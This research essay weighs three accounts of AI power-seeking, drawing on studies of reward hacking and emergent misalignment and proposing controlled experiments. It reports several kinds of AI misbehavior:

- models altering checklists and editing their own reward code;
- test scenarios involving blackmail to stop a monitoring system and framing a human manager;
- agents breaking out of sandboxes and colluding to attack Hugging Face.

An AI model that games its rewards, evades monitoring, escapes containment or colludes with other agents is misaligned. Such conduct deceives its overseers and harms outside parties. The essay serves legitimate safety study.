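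Turner's prediction was right about the two destinations, but in the form he recalled, it contains no figures, so it would also have fitted a mouse that reached the cheese in 20 per cent of mazes. Figures matter because agents differ in which feature they follow. In CoinRun, as Krakovna and Kramar recount, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level when researchers moved the coin from its usual place there, whereas the mouse went to the cheese in most mazes. The reinforcement-history view narrows the features an agent might pursue to those that accompanied reward, but someone who knew only the rewards could not have ranked them.

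### What a uniform draw would have predicted

Turner cited this agent to argue against treating a trained agent's goal as a uniform random draw from all the goals compatible with its training. Those goals include one that rewards cheese throughout training and only the bottom-left square afterwards, along with a huge number of equally strange ones.

Suppose a new maze has 200 open squares, with the cheese on one and 19 others in the top-right region. If each square's reward is drawn independently and a patient agent settles on the best square, it has a 1/10 chance of ending up at the cheese or in that region. The chance of this happening in all of ten such mazes is one in ten billion.

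Krakovna's reply that the theorem can predict power-seeking without identifying the agent's goal also applies here. If the same maze had an exit that permanently ended the run, 200 of the 201 places where the mouse could end up would be inside the maze. A wrong prediction about the cheese therefore doesn't refute a prediction that the mouse will stay. But the figure of 200 in 201 comes from the same uniform draw that predicted destinations so poorly.

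The mouse also faces a choice similar to shutdown, because reaching the cheese ends the game, whereas it can keep revisiting the other squares. Read literally, the theorem implies that in a new maze, most goals compatible with training would make the mouse avoid the cheese. A defender could reply that the end of the game is the same state in every maze and always came with a reward in training. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends on what training rewarded.

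### From false checklists to editing the reward

Mazes have no passwords or graders, so they can show how a tendency carries over but not whether an agent will seek power. Anthropic's 2024 study *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* came closer to testing for power-seeking. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes the study's sequence of five tasks, which a language model could game. Early tasks rewarded the model for telling users what they wanted to hear. In later ones, it could score well by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In the last task, it could edit the code that calculated its reward, which would have given it some control over its training. The researchers used this task only as a test, so they never rewarded the model for such an edit.

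By Turner's count, the model edited its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,000, and he cites this result to defend his essay on reward. The low rate also fits a reinforcement-history view in which tendencies weaken as situations become less like training. But the researchers concluded that a model can go from small deceptions to editing its reward without being trained to do so, and even that low rate supports their conclusion.

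McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the training on a small scale with GPT-4o mini. With the standard method, the model never edited its reward function, and they stopped two of the three runs early because the model had not carried its gaming over to later tasks. In another version, the model made several attempts at each training task, saw its score after each one and reflected on how to do better. After this training, the model edited its reward function in two of three runs, though very rarely.

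Reflection also had a large effect without further training. On one checklist task, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2 per cent of runs where it could reflect and try again. Other models cheated in up to 97 per cent of such runs. This is what the combined view predicts, since the models arrived at cheating by thinking about why an honest attempt had scored badly. However, the researchers had asked them to think about their score, and cheating was the only way to raise it. Reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to edit the reward function.

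### How permission changed the spread

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking (here, getting programs past their tests without solving the problem) in reinforcement learning on the company's own coding tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that models that learned to reward hack also began to sabotage safety research, pretend to be aligned and reason about harmful goals. Researchers call such broad misbehavior from narrow training emergent misalignment.

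Two of the tests directly concern power. In one, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that the company will expand its AI trading programme if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can gain influence by inventing a violation. In the other, the model can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would monitor the model.

The researchers then told some models during training that hacking was acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models still learned to hack, but emergent misalignment was 75 to 90 per cent lower. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example in which a model trains on answers that are always in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompt tells it to speak Spanish,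 it later answers in English but still uses capitals.

This result is a problem for any account that considers only which acts were rewarded. Two migration agents could use the same passwords in the same practice tasks and earn the same points, but with different instructions. One agent's instructions permit it to use any password it finds, while the other's don't mention permission. A forecaster who knew only how often each act was rewarded would expect both agents to behave the same way on a new server. The Anthropic result suggests that the agent without permission would be more likely to misbehave there.

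A defender of the reinforcement-history view can reply that the two agents were also rewarded for different reasoning. Before logging in, one might write "the instructions allow this" and the other "nobody will notice". A good score makes the reasoning more likely as well as the login, and "nobody will notice" can justify far more than logging in. This reply requires the record of rewards to include what the agent was told and what it was thinking when it acted.

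Someone who worked on a related project offers a different explanation in a comment under *Inoculation prompting*. The prompt makes the model behave badly from the start, so training doesn't need to strengthen a "reward hacking persona". The earlier update rule shows how this could work. Training has to raise the log-odds of hacking by 9.2 to take the rate from 1 per cent of attempts to 99 per cent, but by only 2.4 if the prompt alone brings the rate to 90 per cent. If the spread depends on how much training changes the network, permission would reduce it even if the written reasoning stayed the same.

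Dubiński and colleagues tested the role of reasoning in a simpler setting. They trained DeepSeek-V3.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that presented this as a game. Under the same prompt, 18.4 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1 per cent when the training answers included written reasoning that gave an innocent explanation for the errors. This supports the defender's reply, but training on similar answers with the reasoning removed also lowered the rate, to 6.3 per cent, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the fall. They also trained the model by having it imitate written answers, not by reinforcement learning.

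### Misbehavior tied to the training prompt

Permission might also hide misbehavior instead of preventing it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) argues that a fixed training prompt can tie whatever the model learns to that prompt. A test without the prompt would then miss the misbehavior.

Dubiński and colleagues found many cases of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip, even though the conversation had nothing to do with recipes.

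This is good evidence that similarity to training matters, as the reinforcement-history view predicts. But it can be hard to guess which similarities matter. In another experiment, the training data gave a model a Hitler persona. Adding a prompt during training that invited the model to adopt an unexpected character usually kept the persona from appearing in tests without a prompt. But telling the model during testing never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back in some runs. The two prompts share several words but have opposite meanings, so a developer who judged similarity by meaning would have picked the second as a safeguard.

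Permitting a behaviour in the training prompt probably does more than tie the behaviour to that prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested three models with 6.9 billion weights and found that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less. Prompts that described the unwanted behaviour worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the test included the same prompt. If training had only tied the misbehaviour to the prompt, using the prompt again should have brought all of it back.

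### Attempts to repeat the result in 2026

Jose and Stastny reproduced both the spread and the effect of permission. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a program could pass only by cheating. The five runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1. When the training prompt called hacking acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it scored close to models that had not learned to cheat.

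They then tried to give the model this attitude in advance by training it, before reinforcement learning, on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended it in debate, but this professed belief did not substitute for permission in the prompt. After the model learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. The documents had already raised its score somewhat before it hacked anything, mainly on the monitoring test.

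A second set of documents claimed that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences. A model that had read them gave more such answers to ethical questions after it learned to hack, although the coding tasks never rewarded it for an answer about ethics. Hacking had no such effect on a model that hadn't read them. Rewarding an act can therefore strengthen whatever the network already associates with it. If a network associates stolen passwords with machines that refuse to be switched off, rewarding it for using passwords may also make it more likely to resist being switched off. Predicting this would require knowing the network's associations as well as its rewards. Jose and Stastny used only one model and one set of tasks, so other networks may respond differently.

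Other teams have found that reward hacking leads to much less wider misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained open models from the OLMo and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to hack in most set-ups but became misaligned only in some. A small OLMo model framed the human manager in 65 per cent of trials in one run and 39 per cent in another that differed only in its random seed. Permission to hack gave no clear benefit, and the highest rates on the two tests about power came from models given that permission. Golechha and colleagues later agreed that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much about this.

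They also found that the rewarded reasoning can be hard to check in practice, because some models worked through a problem honestly in writing and then submitted a hack anyway. A developer reading those transcripts would have seen honest reasoning even though the reward was for cheating. In the two runs they compared, this was more common with a stronger penalty for departing from the starting network.

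In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of coding tasks, without documents or hints about possible hacks. Both models learned to hack and sometimes did so in unfamiliar tasks, mostly those that involved code or had an obvious score. Training produced essentially no misalignment on the tests from Anthropic's study. The models were capable of misalignment, since both became misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code instead.

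GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it hacked. Training repeatedly rewarded that reasoning, but this didn't lead to sabotage or deception elsewhere. This counts against a simple version of the defender's reply, that rewarding openly dishonest reasoning is enough to make a model dishonest in general. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that documents or prompts about hacking lead a model to learn hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Without such documents or prompts, the model may just learn a collection of tricks.

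In another experiment, instead of being given permission to hack, the models were told that hacking was evil and that they must never do it. Hacking fell briefly and then rose again, but misalignment elsewhere did not increase. The models never mentioned the ban in their reasoning, so training may not have rewarded thoughts about defying it. One reader asked whether the models would misbehave under prompts that resembled the training tasks, as the fish recipes would suggest.

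In one of the unfamiliar tasks, the model had to speed up a calculation and could try to get more processors than it was allowed. It cheated more on this task as training went on, but mainly by doing the long calculations in advance and reusing the answers during the timed run. This trick was useful only for the test, while more processors would also have been useful for many other goals.

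## Experiments that could separate the views

The models Yudelson and Ivanov trained differed from Anthropic's in their tasks, prompts and networks, so nobody can tell which difference kept the misbehavior from spreading. Most comparisons between finished models have the same problem. A cleaner experiment would train identical copies of one model, change only how often training rewards gaining power, and then change only how much having power would help in the test.

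### Training the copies

Suppose researchers make 25 copies of the migration agent and divide them into five groups. Every copy is trained on migrations in which a configuration file contains an administrator's password. Logging in with it adds 1 point to the reward in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the group, and does not change the reward in the rest. The tasks that offer the extra point must look the same as the others, or the agent would learn to log in only in those tasks.

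Each group needs several copies because chance can strongly affect training, as it did in the two runs by Golechha and colleagues that differed only in their random seed.

The groups might also end up with different levels of skill. To control for this, the researchers could save versions of every copy during training, test them on migrations without a password, and compare versions that complete the same share, say 80 per cent. Those versions may have trained for different lengths of time, which can change the login rate, so the researchers should also compare versions with equal amounts of training. They should count the rewarded logins in each run too, in case a copy never tried the password.

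Another copy, given no migration training, would show what the model does without it. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, recommend such a baseline but point out that it shows only that the training history changed something. To identify which feature of the history was responsible, they ask for a control that differs only in that feature. Here, the control would log in as often as a copy in the 100 per cent group and receive as many points, but its points would not depend on logging in.

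### Varying the options

The researchers then stop all training and test the copies on a cloud service that none of them has seen. Each test starts in a new conversation and offers an administrator's role in a menu. If the agent declines the role, it can finish with the data in only one arrangement. If it takes the role, it gives up that arrangement but can reach one, three or nine others, depending on the test. The two choices lead to separate sets of outcomes, as the theorem requires.

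The table shows each view's prediction of how often the agent will take the role. Cells with three figures give the predictions for one, three and nine further outcomes.

| Payoff frequency in training | Theorem-based view | Reinforcement-history view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50, 75, 90% | 1% | 21, 49, 87% |
| 25% | 50, 75, 90% | 3% | 23, 51, 87% |
| 50% | 50, 75, 90% | 11% | 29, 54, 88% |
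| 75% | 50, 75, 90% | 30% | 44, 64, 91% |
| 100% | 50, 75, 90% | 60% | 68, 80, 95% |

These figures are idealisations. The theorem-based figures assume no discounting and independent, identically distributed rewards. The reinforcement-history figures come from the earlier formula for login rates, with a starting rate of 1 per cent and β = 0.2, and assume that everything the agent learned about passwords carries over to the role. The combined figures assume that the agent takes the role either out of habit, at the rate in the column to the left, or because it sees that a new arrangement would do the job better. Each new arrangement has a 20 per cent chance of being better.

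A real model probably won't match these numbers, but the patterns are easier to test. If only payoff frequency matters, the rates rise down the table and stay the same across the three option counts. If only the number of options matters, the five groups behave alike. The group with a payoff frequency of zero is the most informative, because rewarded logins could not cause a steep rise with the number of options in that group.

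Low rates in every group would be harder to interpret, because the copies might have learned to use passwords without connecting them to roles in a menu. So the researchers would also need to test the copies on a familiar server with a password file. If the groups differ there but not on the cloud service, the training worked but its effect didn't carry over. The result would test the reinforcement-history view only if its proponents said in advance how similar the cloud service is to the training tasks.

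The combined view also predicts that the number of options matters more to better planners. Researchers could vary planning without retraining by letting a copy write out its reasoning in some trials and making it choose at once in others. Suppose that a copy choosing at once spots a better arrangement half as often as one that reasons first. With a payoff frequency of zero, it would take the role in 11, 28 and then 62 per cent of trials as the number of further outcomes rose from one to nine. That is an increase of 51 percentage points, compared with 66 for a copy that reasons first.

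### How many trials it would take

Telling a rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent takes about 200 independent trials in each group. A standard formula for the number of trials per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. (Statisticians call that chance "power", which has nothing to do with the power an agent seeks.) With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, n is 196.

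Larger differences take fewer trials to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 50 per cent from one of 75 per cent takes about 55 trials per group, compared with about 760 for 1 per cent and 3 per cent. Detecting the difference between the two kinds of planner would take about 200 trials in each of four groups. The main experiment would need 3,000 trials in total, with 200 for every combination of payoff frequency and option count.

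Alparslan and colleagues tested each version of their model on the same 76 prompts. With 76 independent trials per group, researchers would detect a difference between power-seeking rates of 10 and 20 per cent only about 40 per cent of the time. Using the same prompts for every version makes detection more likely, because some prompts elicit more power-seeking than others and those differences partly cancel when the versions are compared.

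Repeating a task is much less useful than adding a new one. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and noted that repeated samples from the same point in a transcript were so highly correlated that taking more would barely improve its precision. If researchers run 20 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.3, the usual correction makes the 200 attempts equivalent to only about 54 independent ones (200 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.3). Trials of the same trained copy are also correlated, so researchers can't make up for having only one copy per group by testing it thousands of times.

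### Making power useless

Power-seeking that rises with the number of options could support either the theorem-based view or the combined view, since more options make it more likely that one of them helps with the job. To separate the two views, researchers can make power useless for the job and see whether the agent still takes it. This is a form of outcome devaluation, the test that Gillan and colleagues used on people.

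*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes the classic version of the test, in which researchers train animals to work for food and then pair the food with an aversive injection of lithium chloride. The animals typically lose their motivation to get the food, but after extensive training they often keep performing the action that used to produce it. The researchers give no food during the final test, as *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, so the animals can't learn during it that the action has become pointless. An animal that stops must therefore be using what it already knows.

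For the migration agent, suppose that the role opens nine further arrangements, and that some of them include an archive the customer wants. The customer then cancels the request for the archive. The role still opens nine arrangements, but none of them does the job better than the one available without it. An agent that took the role by planning should stop taking it, and an agent acting from habit should carry on. With the assumptions of the earlier table, the predictions are:

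| Payoff frequency and usefulness of the role | Theorem-based view | Reinforcement-history view | Combined view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, role useful | 90% | 1% | 87% |
| 0%, role useless | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 100%, role useful | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| 100%, role useless | 90% | 60% | 60% |

A fall in the 100 per cent group would not by itself refute the reinforcement-history view. Training might have strengthened a way of reasoning, such as "use any access that helps", and an agent that reasons this way would stop once the access no longer helped. The copies with a payoff frequency of zero were never rewarded for reasoning this way about passwords. If they take the role when it helps and leave it when it doesn't, the combined view explains their behavior better, unless the rest of their training rewarded them for finding other kinds of access.

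An agent could also pass this test without planning each step. It might store an estimate of which states usually follow each action (a successor representation) and combine it with how much it currently values those states. After the customer cancels the archive, the agent would stop taking the role because it no longer values the states that follow. But if the customer still wanted the archive and the company moved it somewhere only the ordinary account could reach, the agent would keep taking the role until experience corrected its stored estimate.

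Researchers therefore need to change what the agent wants in some trials and where the role leads in others. A planner should stop seeking the role in both cases, while an agent acting from habit should continue. *Predictive representations* describes an experiment that used both kinds of change to tell the three kinds of learner apart.

An agent might also keep taking the role because it missed or doubted the news. To check, researchers could train every copy to use a second tool that gives it no power, such as a file compressor, rewarding its use as often as taking the role. They would then make the compressor useless and announce the change in the same way. If a copy drops the compressor but keeps taking the role, neither inattention nor a general tendency to form habits explains this well. The useless keys in the mazes of Arghal and colleagues were an accidental version of the devaluation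 test, but they lacked this comparison.

### Other explanations for the same results

Every copy has the same pretraining, so stories about power-hungry machines can't by themselves explain a difference between the groups. But rewarding logins might bring out a character the model learned from those stories. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. None had ruled out that the machine was extrapolating from its training text.

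The researchers suggest comparing a trained model with a "told copy", the same model before training, with the training history in its prompt. If the told copy takes the role as often as a copy from the 100 per cent group, reading about the rewards has the same effect as receiving them. If it doesn't, the researchers still have to show that the told copy can use such a description on some other task. Another copy could play a power-hungry AI. If it takes the role less often than the trained copies, the character alone doesn't account for their behavior.

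The effect of the number of options might come from familiar text rather than planning. To check this, the researchers could show the test prompts to models from other developers and ask them to predict the results. Schulz and Scheuber tried this with a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Models from three other developers predicted that the score would rise and by how much. If outside models can predict the effect of adding options as well, that effect is weak evidence of planning.

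A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Summerfield and colleagues discuss research in which models could distinguish transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations, but they caution that a model that can classify someone else's transcript may not know when it is being tested itself. Researchers can avoid this dispute by adding signs of a real company to half the trials in every group and comparing how often the copies take the role.

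A model's written statements about the test are a poor substitute for this comparison. In one experiment, Anthropic edited a transcript to add evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was on the real internet. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model still took actions outside its sandbox in about 45 per cent of runs.

Unclear instructions can make an obedient agent look power-seeking. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told both to finish its work and to shut down might waver, just as it would when choosing between two desserts if its instructions favored one and its information favored the other. Experimenters can address this by running the test with instructions that permit the role, forbid it, or don't mention it, and by including a harmless conflict of the same form, such as one over file formats.

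In Anthropic's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company's system in about 69 per cent of replays from one set of transcript points. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, and a direct message from the user cut it to zero. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before it acted, it stopped in 90 per cent of replays, compared with 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Because an instruction's position can affect the result, the migration tests should place the instruction at the same distance from the menu every time.

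Differences in ability can produce false results in either direction. Arghal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks skill, not because its behavior isn't goal-directed, so they test ability first and then change the environment without changing its difficulty. For the migration agent, the researchers would first tell every copy to take the role and confirm that it can. Reaching the role should take the same number of commands in every test, and the menu should be the same length whether the role opens one outcome or nine, with inactive entries filling the gaps. Otherwise, the effect of a longer menu could be mistaken for the effect of more options.

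Finally, people may disagree about what counts as power, as the two judge models in the study by Alparslan and colleagues often did. The researchers could check a server log to see whether an agent took the role, so the main result wouldn't depend on a judge. But they would still have to decide what counts as a separate outcome, which was the weakness that Thorstad's Dreamland example exposed. They could include a version in which the nine arrangements differ only in a timestamp. If the agent treats these as one option, the number of states alone isn't driving its choices. The researchers should publish their definition of an outcome before running the tests, so that nobody can choose the count that best fits the results.

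### Why real incidents decide little

Incidents on real systems are less artificial than these tests, but they rarely show why an agent acted as it did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark scored their work.

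Each view can explain what the agents did after the fact. The agents gained access that gave them many more options, as we would expect on the theorem-based view. Many of them had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so on the combined view they looked for another way to get a passing score. A proponent of the reinforcement-history view could point to a researcher's remark that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether that training had caused the collaboration.

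The investigators would have needed the training record to choose between these explanations. The agreed scope of the investigation excluded how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on that model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which are good evidence of what the agents did and wrote but don't show which earlier behavior had earned a reward.

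There was also no comparison group. Nobody had put copies with a different training history into the same situation, or given half the agents less to gain from the attack. The 700 participants were not independent trials either, because they read one another's messages and handed out assignments. Once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the agents already active on the board quickly joined in, and some of them might not have attacked anything alone.

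Even developers with the full training record can fail to find the cause of a model's behavior. Anthropic searched its models and training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, in which the model tended to explain away signs that its targets were real. Anthropic found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment training environments reduced the bias on a new test, but this does not show where the bias came from.

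Researchers can make a comparison after an incident by editing the transcript and running the model again. The replays of Opus 4.7 are good evidence that the lack of a clear prohibition contributed to its attack, because the researchers changed the notice but not the model. But every replay used the same weights, so the replays can't show which rewards gave the model its tendencies. To find that out, the developer would have to take a version from before the suspect training, train one copy with the suspect tasks and another without them, and run both through a simulation of the incident.
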